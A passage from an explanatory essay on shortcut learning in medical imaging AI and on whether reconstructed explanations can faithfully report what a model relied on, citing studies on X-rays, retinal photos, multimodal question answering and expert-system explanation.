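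Duffy and colleagues then built training sets in which race was linked to sex or age to varying degrees. When race was linked to sex at a setting of 80%, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. As the link became stronger, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.85, which was about the network's AUC for the confounder itself. Linking race to sex made little difference to how well the network predicted sex. The researchers could also distinguish White from other patients using only their other illnesses, with an AUC of 0.62, about the same as the Cedars-Sinai networks achieved from video.

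A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it is detecting something else. But this doesn't explain the X-ray results, where age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Duffy and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to other kinds of image.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Lotter (2024) found technical settings for X-rays, such as the view, to be major contributors to the prediction of race. In one frontal view, the beam passes through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In the other, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. If patients of different races are not equally likely to have each view, the view is a clue to race. Gichoya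 and colleagues had discounted this kind of explanation partly because two of their collections each came from a single place with a single process, which they presumed was independent of race, but Lotter's finding weakens that presumption.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the histogram of grey levels alone. A histogram does not record where any pixel was, so at least some of the signal is independent of anatomy as a radiologist would describe it. Radiologists miss this part because their screens show the image and not the pixel counts. Displaying the histogram would let them see it, but they still would not know why the counts differed between groups. Exposure settings, image-processing software and the amount of soft tissue in the chest can all change a histogram.

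In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the cues in words. Their system uses language and vision models to suggest differences between two sets of X-rays, then scores each suggestion against all the images. They trained a race classifier with about 75% accuracy and compared the X-rays it most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. Many of the differences concerned medical devices, such as the position of an implanted port's tip or the end of a breathing tube. Seven of the ten highest-ranked descriptions of the Asian set emphasised normal-looking lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that models predict race largely from non-biological confounders.

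Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. They described how the images differed but did not test whether removing the devices changed the classifier's answer. Their system can find only differences it can express in radiological language, and on its own benchmark its first suggestion was right 47% of the time. If the classifier relied on a texture that has no name, the system would still have produced a list of tubes and ports. The position of a tube also cannot explain how networks predict race from a histogram.

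The view and the exposure affect the whole image, so they could leave traces in every patch and at every level of detail. They therefore fit the location tests better than any single anatomical feature would. However, race prediction still worked when Gichoya and colleagues used images from one scanner model or one hospital, and it carried over well between hospitals. The most likely explanation is a mixture of technical settings, body build and general health, but nobody has shown how much each contributes or whether together they account for the whole effect. It is also unknown whether people could learn the task. Shen and colleagues point out that clinicians have no training in it.

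These doubts concern networks trained to predict race, and a network trained to diagnose disease may encode much less information about race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from the internal features of a disease classifier, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86. When Sutariya and Petersen did much the same with their own classifier, the AUC was 0.64 on patients from the same hospital and 0.62 on patients from another. They used only frontal images, used one image per patient, and varied the images during training. Earlier work had linked all three choices to lower bias. They also balanced their main test set by disease and race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC to 0.59 for patients from the other hospital and did not change it for patients from the same hospital.

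Even so, Banerjee and colleagues identify a serious problem for oversight. If a diagnostic model used race to misclassify Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. Hospitals would have to find the errors by comparing results between groups of patients.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues surprised eye doctors by reporting that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated this. For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues used a commercial service that requires no programming. They trained a network on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study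 that had also supplied some of Poplin's data. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy was 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital.

On the Moorfields photographs, the network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of patients with a healthy fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision, but for only 69.4% of those with foveal disease. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for the prediction. The network may instead have done worse because it had seen few diseased eyes in training, since UK Biobank participants are mostly healthy. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* gives some support to this second explanation, because its networks predicted sex successfully after training on eyes damaged by diabetes.

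The network also got 77.0% right on photographs that retina specialists had rejected because the main structures were unclear. Korot and colleagues attribute this to slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. Some of the information about sex may not be visible in a photograph. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs with optical coherence tomography, a scan that records the layers of the retina in depth. In a mixed group of eye patients, the AUC was 0.80 for photographs, 0.84 for single cross-sections and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans.

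However, people can measure part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group that used features eye doctors already knew, such as the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In young adults, women's retinas had more green and blue, a more oval disc, and one artery closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model based on such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78. Korot and colleagues take the gap between this and their own 0.93 as evidence of the limits of features chosen by people. But the simple model was trained on only 111 images, so the gap reflects the amount of data as much as the features.

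Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the central area that includes the fovea. Together these are most of what an eye doctor would look at, so the maps did not establish which features the networks used. Ilanchezian (2021) described the heat-map evidence as tentative.

### Teaching people to see the signal

A study described in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) tested whether doctors could learn to identify a person's sex from the retina. Ipek Oruç and her colleagues trained a network to do this, then used visualisations of what it responded to to form hypotheses about visible differences. They taught the resulting features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists had performed at chance, no better than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better,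 improving by about 2.6 standard deviations.

At least part of the retinal signal was therefore visible to people, and the doctors had missed it earlier because they had not learned to look for it. The study does not show that the network depends on the same features for its accuracy. Retinas could also contain differences that only a network can detect, and the network might rely mainly on those.

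People can also learn to recognize a visual signal that no one has described to them. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, showed mammograms to people with no medical training and told them after each response whether it was correct. They learned to detect certain patterns of cancer at above-chance rates, and their eye movements over the images changed. Someone who learns this way, like the network, may give the right answer without being able to explain what it is based on.

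Given these results, it is risky to conclude that experts cannot perceive a signal just because they perform at chance. A fairer test would give them examples with feedback and let them adjust the contrast or see summaries such as a histogram. If they still could not do the task, that would be better evidence that they cannot perceive the signal, although a different way of teaching them might work.

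### Explaining an answer when nobody can locate the signal

When a signal has no known location, as with race in X-rays, an explanation can still describe how the model responds to changes in its input. It might state that blurring the image makes the prediction much worse, or that covering any one region makes little difference. Such statements can be faithful, provided they come from tests on the model itself and not on new models trained with altered data. They can also rule out some possibilities. For example, if erasing every tube and port left a network's predictions of race unchanged, doctors would know that the devices were not the reason.

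An explanation can also show how far the known evidence accounts for the model's answer. Suppose that in the two-cue task the expert's cue indicates "healthy" but the model answers "diseased". An honest explanation would be that the known cue indicates the opposite, that the model is relying on something nobody has identified, and that the model is right in about 69% of such cases. An expert can use this to decide what to do next, even though it does not describe the unknown cue. The percentage applies only to patients like those the data came from.

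A heat map always highlights something, and a doctor who sees colour over the heart will naturally assume that the heart's appearance explains the model's answer. But when the information is repeated across the image or contained in its overall brightness, the highlighted region may be no more important than many others. In such cases, it would be less satisfying but more accurate to say that the signal has no known location.

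This kind of explanation does not let an expert check the reasoning for a particular patient. An eye doctor who reads that a network responded to an unidentified pattern cannot look at the photograph and judge whether the pattern is there. The doctor can check the network's answer against the sex in the patient's record, but the reason for the answer remains unknown.

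## Information that experts can see but would not count as evidence

Many of the cues that models use are visible in the image or recorded in the patient's notes, but experts give them no weight or the opposite weight. Any radiologist can find a chest drain on an X-ray and decide whether it should count, but no expert can do this with a pattern that nobody has identified. The letter at the edge of an X-ray that marks the patient's left or right side, for example, has no weight in a diagnosis of pneumonia. Doctors worry more about pneumonia in a patient who also has asthma, but one model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

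If an expert refuses to count a cue as evidence because they think it has nothing to do with the outcome, data can prove them wrong. Before 2018, few eye doctors would have counted anything in a photograph of the retina as evidence of the patient's sex, but these photographs do contain such evidence. High accuracy does not, however, refute an expert who accepts that a cue is predictive but objects that it will stop working elsewhere or does not help with the decision at hand.

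Hospitals use portable X-ray scanners for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients may well have pneumonia more often than others. The choice of scanner is therefore informative, although a radiologist would be right to say that it is not a sign of pneumonia in a particular patient's lungs.

### Networks that recognised where an X-ray came from

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and also tested on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia" far more often (34.2%) than those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Mount Sinai's patients were often sicker, and its labelling software also counted cases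 where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because an AUC compares every positive case with every negative one, including cases from different hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of all the pairs, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

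A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right about more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network told apart X-rays from two departments within Mount Sinai without error in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed. Anyone could have seen the reversal, but the researchers noticed it only when they went through the images by hand afterwards.

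These results show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
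|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was tied to the disease in the training data, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Only the network trained on equal rates of pneumonia did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals, though the last column is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The original network's AUC of 0.931 at the training hospitals gave a false idea of how good it was, since it scored 0.815 in Indiana. Nothing suggests that pooling the data made it worse, because networks trained on a single hospital's images scored 0.725 and 0.756 there.

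During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers gave their networks an even easier shortcut by taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way. The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same collections and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. They then tried two collections from a single region, expecting fewer differences between them, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The drop was similar with simpler networks, and also when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

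DeGrave and colleagues also replaced the left-or-right marker in one positive X-ray with one from a negative X-ray, and the network's odds in favour of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The network's answer therefore depended partly on the marker, but 80 to 1 is still a confident diagnosis, so the network must have used other information too. Some of that information may have been medical. The team trained another network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. It altered markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of the disease.

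*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that in 2024 Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans, and that it did so with moderate accuracy. Nobody thinks that eating beans changes the knee, so valid evidence for this prediction is hard to imagine. But diet can vary with sex, age, weight and where people live, and an X-ray may carry traces of all of these, as well as of the clinic that took it. The predictions came with heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious.

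### Answering questions about an image that is missing

The networks in these studies received only an image. A *multimodal* model also accepts text, so it can also use the wording of a question as a cue. Developers often test such models with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions about medical images and present the scores as evidence that the models can interpret the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported that leading models often answered correctly even without the images.

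In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on six collections of image-based questions, three of them medical. They left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had achieved with the images. Part of this is luck, since a model that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. But on one medical collection with five options per question, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, GPT-5.1 was right about 44% of the time without images and 65.5% with them.

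Some of the remaining accuracy is also legitimate, because some questions describe the case, and a doctor would use that description to narrow down the diagnosis. But a doctor would not count patterns in the wording of correct answers as evidence. Asadi and colleagues showed how much such patterns can help a model. They trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 questions from a public collection about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, the model did better than every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

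Questions whose wording gives away the answer are hard to filter out. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the image out without telling it. Asking models to guess will therefore miss some of these questions. The researchers instead discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed about three-quarters of each collection they tried it on. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter probably overcorrected, because it also discards questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

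How much a model can infer from the wording alone depends on the test. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a collection of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the images did little better than chance. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), the largest model in the comparison got 27.7% right from the answer options alone. Adding the question text raised this by 26.9 percentage points, adding only the image raised it by 21.2, and adding both raised it by 37.5. The model was evidently using the image, but the two gains overlap, so some of what the image contributed was also available from the text. A separate model that received no images scored 53.75%, outperforming four of the eight multimodal models, which did receive them.

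A model that can answer without an image might still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that removing the image is a poor test of whether it does. When they replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three multimodal models said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

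The team therefore kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. When the correct answer stayed the same, the systems that used the image kept 74–82% of their correct answers. When the correct answer was reversed, they should have changed all of those answers, but they changed only 48–60%. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to everything. That would earn a perfect score on the 452 questions for which "yes" was always correct, where a language model that saw no images scored 91.8%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Asadi and colleagues' result against radiologists therefore depended heavily on which questions were used.

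If a model's answer changes when an X-ray is swapped for one with the opposite correct answer, the model is responding to something in the image, but not necessarily to the finding in the question. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the two X-rays may also differ in the tubes they show or the kind of scanner used. A multimodal model can use the same image shortcuts as the earlier networks, as well as shortcuts in the text.

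### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A hospital's marker stops being useful once a model is tested elsewhere. Other patterns may hold in every hospital and still be dangerous to act on. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, retells an example from a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues, who trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model has the form:

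log odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each *x*ⱼ is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each function *f*ⱼ converts one fact into an amount of risk, and the last term does the same for pairs of facts. A doctor can plot any of these functions to see what the model has learned. The plot for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk.

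Any physician would expect the reverse, because asthma is a lung disease. But the model was highly accurate on its test data, and the pattern did exist in the data. Caruana and colleagues concluded that patients with asthma probably did better because doctors tend to treat their lung problems quickly and aggressively. The model had no information about this extra care, so it linked the better outcomes to asthma itself.

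Acting on the pattern would be dangerous. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without prompt treatment and 5% die with it, and that hospitals treat all of them promptly. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 10% die. A model trained on these records will correctly estimate a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. If a hospital uses the model to decide which patients to send home, it will send home those with asthma first, and 20% of them will die. The model estimated the risk for asthma patients who receive the usual care, but the hospital needed to know their risk without prompt treatment.

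More data of the same kind would not have helped, because in this example no patient with asthma went untreated. Someone had to know that asthma damages the lungs, which made the result suspicious, and that hospitals treat these patients differently, which explained it. The doctors' belief that asthma raises the risk did not correctly predict outcomes for the patients in the records, but it was the right belief to use in deciding whom to treat.

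This knowledge also affects how to repair the model. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, but if asthma makes pneumonia worse, zero is wrong too. Weld suggests instead adding a record of whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retraining the model. The retrained model would probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk. He notes that any learning system can make this kind of mistake when an important variable is missing. With a neural network, experts would not have had a plot in which to see the mistake.

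Medical knowledge is less useful for judging other parts of the same model. The predicted risk jumps at age 86 and drops again after 100. Weld suggests that doctors may treat patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively once they reach 100. A doctor has no firm expectation about the risk at either age to check the plot against.

### Tests that separate a shortcut from valid evidence

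When experts cannot tell from what they already know whether to trust a cue, the most common way to find out is to test the model on patients from somewhere else. Suppose a new hospital installs the model from the two-cue example, which always gives the answer indicated by S, the cue unknown to the expert. There, S is no better than a coin toss, while the expert's cue, H, works as well as before.

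| | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Expert's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cases in which model and expert agree | 74% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy when they agree (it reports 97% confidence) | 97% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy when they disagree (it reports 69% confidence) | 69% | 20% |

The hospital could notice a problem before it knew any of the correct answers, because the model and the expert would disagree in half of all cases instead of about a quarter. The most harm would also occur in these disagreements. Siding with the model made sense at the original site, but anyone who kept doing so at the new site would be wrong in four out of five disagreements.

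A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that relies on valid signs could also do worse if the hospital has different patients, defines the disease differently or takes worse images. DeGrave and colleagues checked their labels for this reason. Even if accuracy fell because the model relied on S, S may still be partly predictive at the new hospital, and the model will still beat the expert as long as S is right more than 80% of the time.

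Good results at a new site can also mislead. DeGrave and colleagues note that if men and women have different rates of COVID-19, a network could use a patient's sex to improve its score in many hospitals without detecting the disease. Chest drains are common in patients treated for pneumothorax at any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that relies on drains might do well on every hospital's archive and then miss pneumothorax in untreated patients in the emergency department. Testing on another hospital's archive changes the place but not the stage of the patients' care, which also matters.

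A second approach is to change only the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *RoentMod* describes a system that adds signs of one disease to a real X-ray with no abnormal findings. When its developers ran existing diagnostic models on the edited images, the models often gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. The models may have been using a shortcut based on diseases that tend to occur together. The higher probabilities could also be reasonable, if the added signs are consistent with more than one disease. Or they might be a side effect of the edit, if it changed more than the developers intended.

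Covering part of an image is easier than editing it, but less precise. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, accuracy on masked images showed no such evidence, but a network could still have used the wrong feature of the right part of the eye.

Even a perfect edit would show only whether the model depends on the cue. A network that relies on the edge of the lung would fail if someone erased it, just as one that relies on the drain would fail without it. To judge whether the cue deserves any weight, someone has to ask where it comes from.

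Timing is often the simplest thing to check. A model meant to help with a decision cannot use information that exists only because somebody has already made that decision. This rules out the chest drain for diagnosing a new pneumothorax. It also rules out the arrows that DeGrave and colleagues found on some COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications, if the publications' authors drew them to point out the disease. The check requires knowing how the hospital works and when each item entered the record, but not access to the inside of the model. Passing the check does not establish that a cue is acceptable. Both asthma and the left-or-right marker pass, because asthma comes before pneumonia and a technician places the marker before anyone reads the X-ray.

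Some early cues also reflect another person's judgement. When a nurse or doctor orders a portable scan because a patient looks very ill, the type of scanner, which can be detected from the image, reflects that judgement. A model that uses this cue may be right more often, but a doctor who takes its answer as a second opinion will partly be getting the first opinion again.

Some of these cues are causally connected to the outcome. *SHORTKIT-ML* defines shortcuts as non-causal signals that become unreliable when the data change, but these two properties do not always occur together. The disease causes both the chest drain and the visible lung edge, but the drain also depends on a doctor's decision, so it is missing in exactly the patients whom nobody has diagnosed. Asthma itself makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to extra care, which makes pneumonia less dangerous.

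| Cue and prediction | Would it work in other hospitals? | Is it there before the decision? | How is it connected to the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-or-right marker, for pneumonia | No, unless the markers happen to match | Yes | Only through the hospital's mix of patients |
| Chest drain, for pneumothorax | Yes, in treated patients | No | Doctors insert it after the diagnosis |
| Portable scanner, for pneumonia | Probably, where hospitals use it for the sickest patients | Yes | Illness affects the choice of scanner |
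| Asthma, for death from pneumonia | Yes, where these patients get extra care | Yes | Raises the risk directly, lowers it through care |
| Fine detail in mammograms that radiologists do not use, for cancer | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

The last row covers the fine detail that Makino and colleagues found networks using in mammograms. Radiologists have no established account of how this detail might relate to cancer, but their lack of one is only weak evidence that it is unrelated, since the same is true of any undiscovered sign. If experts gave weight only to cues with a known causal route, they would reject every such sign along with the shortcuts. They can reasonably ask for more evidence instead. If the detail still predicted cancer in hospitals with different scanners and patients, and in mammograms taken before anyone suspected a tumour, the claim that it is irrelevant would become hard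 to defend, even if nobody could explain the connection.

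## Explaining an answer by domain knowledge it may not rest on

If a network based a diagnosis on this fine detail, a second program could still give the radiologist a sound medical argument for the diagnosis, built afterwards from established signs of cancer. Researchers developed such programs decades ago for expert systems, which, like MYCIN, reason with rules that people wrote. Wick and Thompson presented the idea in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and returned to it in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

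### A separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson argued that traces like MYCIN's, which list the rules a system applied, suit the engineers who maintain the system far better than the people who use it. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganise the system's reasoning and add further knowledge to support the result. They therefore made explanation a separate task, and distinguished the *line of reasoning*, the steps the system took to reach its answer, from the *line of explanation*, a route from the evidence to the same answer that another process works out afterwards.

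Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, explained an expert system's answers. The expert system, which REX left unchanged, solved the problem and produced a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter chose which clues to pass on to an explanation module, which searched its own store of domain knowledge for concepts that would justify them. Another module then put the result into ordinary language. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, describe the outcome as a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion.

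Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compares this with how people explain things. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. If a system's method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can present an easier one. Wick also thinks the process could help check rules that a system has learned from experience, because trying to justify a rule might reveal exceptions that learning had missed.

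A trace can be hard to follow even when every step in it is correct. Barzilay and colleagues worked on a program that recommended computer security measures. Its rules used a relation with five parts: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. The explanations used a simpler relation with two parts, a defence and the damage it prevents. The program filled in this simpler relation as it reasoned. This avoided a weakness they saw in REX, whose explainer had to repeat much of the expert system's work. The simpler relation left a lot out, but it described the same defences and damages that the rules had used.

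*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a tool that explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using the planner's reasoning trace. When a user asked why a cutting insert should be size 15, RIETO found the rules about insert size that applied to the part and agreed with the plan. It presented the most specific one, which was that cuts with a medium chip section need a square insert of size 15. The user could then ask why that rule held or where it came from, and RIETO would name the textbook. If all the applicable rules led to a different size, RIETO reported that it could not justify the plan and listed those rules.

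Kühn and Birk ask whether such explanations deceive the user, since the planning program may have used different knowledge to make the plan. They agree that engineers checking the program need to see the trace. But people who use the plan mainly need to know whether it is good, and for this Kühn and Birk expected RIETO's arguments to be more reliable than the plan itself. The planner had to ignore some relevant knowledge to finish at all, while RIETO could apply everything in the knowledge base to one detail. Both programs used the same knowledge base, so the planner had no information that RIETO lacked.

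### When the model has information that the explainer lacks

A learned model does not share a knowledge base with anyone. Suppose a tool like RIETO has to explain the model in the two-cue example, which always gives the answer indicated by the unknown cue, S. The tool can use only the expert's cue, H. H has no effect on the model's answers, which would be the same if H were reversed in every case. But H agrees with the model in 74% of cases, and in those cases the tool can cite H. Its explanation looks right because H does point to the model's answer, and that answer is correct in 97% of these cases.

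In the other 26% of cases, H contradicts the answer, and the tool can only report that it has no justification for the answer. Kühn and Birk would trust the tool in these cases because they assumed that it drew on more knowledge than the plan did. But a learned model may draw on more knowledge than the tool does. The model is right in 69% of these disagreements, so an expert who sided with the tool would usually reject a correct answer.

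A model may also use H to set its confidence, as the best possible classifier for this task does. Citing H would then explain why the model reports 97% confidence rather than 69%, but not why it chose that answer.

Most fields have more than one accepted cue, which makes a supporting reason easier to find. Suppose the expert knows three cues like H, each right 80% of the time, and all the cues err independently. At least one of the three agrees with the model in 94% of cases. A tool that mentions only the supporting cues can therefore nearly always give a convincing explanation without naming anything the model used. In the remaining 6% of cases, where no known cue supports the answer, the model is wrong about 88% of the time. Reporting that no supporting cue was found would warn the expert that the answer is probably wrong, but the expert loses this warning if the tool always produces a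 reason.

### The argument that some answers have no good explanation

The trouble with H is an instance of a more general argument:

1. An explanation should name what the answer rested on.
2. It should use terms that its recipient understands.
3. Some answers rest on information for which the recipient has no such terms.
4. So for those answers, no explanation meets both demands.

Whether step 1 is right depends on what the recipient wants to know. Wick separates *world explanations*, which cover things like how the heart works, from *decision explanations*, which cover the steps behind a conclusion. A doctor who asks why a patient is short of breath may be satisfied with a world explanation, which need not mention the model. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, also challenge the assumption that explaining an AI system means showing its internal workings, and would start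 from the needs of its users. This is a good reason to offer doctors an argument about the patient as grounds for accepting the answer, but not to present that argument as how the model reached it.

Some people do need the decision explanation. In an example from *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022), a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was too low. Fleisher argues that the lender owes her the reason for the decision, so income must actually have driven it. The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the provider and the user both want accurate explanations, from adversarial ones. A lender worried about complaints might be in an adversarial setting, and if it were free to reconstruct an explanation, it could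 pick the most respectable reason available.

An explanation should be able to include evidence against the answer, even when it draws on domain knowledge. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticises decision tools for recommending one answer and giving reasons for it even when their confidence in it is low. RIETO did better. If a user proposed a different value, it listed the arguments for the plan, those for the alternative and those that fitted both.

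Whether an answer meets the second step depends on who receives the explanation. Fleisher defines a model as explainable *to* a particular person, so the same explanation may succeed with an engineer and fail with a patient. People can also learn new terms. A radiologist who has seen twenty examples of an unnamed texture may be able to recognise it, and in that sense have a term for it, without knowing what it has to do with cancer. More answers can meet the second step if it requires only recognition than if it requires a link to the rest of medicine.

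Step 3 is a claim about what experts know at a given time. Nobody has terms for all of the information that lets networks predict race from X-rays, but people can be taught to recognize some of the information about sex in photographs of the retina. Fleisher expects the general problem to persist. He writes that even if researchers found out exactly what a network tracks, the features would probably be "complex and higher-level, and so will appear inscrutable or gerrymandered".

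The conclusion follows only if step 1 requires an explanation to name everything the answer rested on. If naming part of it is enough, an explanation could mention the understandable part and leave out the rest.

### Whether a partly false explanation can help

Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues (2021), critics of post hoc explanation, who wrote that such methods give people only "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs their objection using LIME, the method that found the snow in the husky photograph. LIME makes many copies of an image with different parts greyed out and records the classifier's answer to each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, making the copies closest to the original count more in the fit, and reports the parts with the largest weights. The weighted sum is a different function from the network and sometimes predicts a different answer, so the critics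 infer that it cannot provide much understanding of the network.

Fleisher accepts both facts about LIME but rejects the inference, because scientists learn much from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is approximately true over a wide and well-understood range of conditions. Students who learn it understand gases better.

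Fleisher's second example is less realistic still. Vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for bats that have not, and biologists have explained this with a game in which sharing benefits a bat in the long run if others return the favour. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions leave out things that affect how bats evolve, which makes the benefit of returned favours easier to see. He thinks LIME's simplifications work in the same way. They make the explanation short enough to grasp, set unimportant parts of the input to zero, and direct attention to the factors a person cares about.

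This is a good defence of simplification, but it does not cover every explanation in familiar terms. The gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules in conditions where it hardly affects the pressure, whereas an explanation that leaves out S omits the only thing that decides the model's answers. The bat model also omits things that matter, but the pattern it keeps is real. Fleisher defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, meaning regular ways in which changing one thing changes another. If a model simply copies S, changing H does not change its answers, so an explanation that cites H contains no such pattern and fails his test.

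Fleisher adds that people are not usually interested in patterns they cannot understand. A refused applicant wants to know what she could change to get a different result next time. If a small rise in income would have changed the decision, telling her so is useful, even if the model also used a hundred obscure features. But if none of the factors she understands would have made a difference, they are irrelevant even if they interest her.

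How the simple model is built also matters. The rule "answer whatever H indicates" reproduces the model's answers in 74% of the recorded cases, so a method that fitted simple rules to those records could produce this rule as a rough approximation of the model. A method like LIME would avoid the mistake if it could alter H and S separately, because the model's answer would change with S but not with H. Physicists can test the gas law similarly, by compressing or heating a gas and measuring the result.

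Fleisher concedes that existing methods may not often meet the standard he sets. LIME and SHAP, a similar method, can pick out different features as most important for the same answer, and some methods are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle, but that is enough to weaken the four-step argument. The argument still holds when no understandable information affected the answer. When some did, an explanation can partly meet both demands, provided the recipient knows that it is incomplete.

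### Three ways to go wrong in familiar terms

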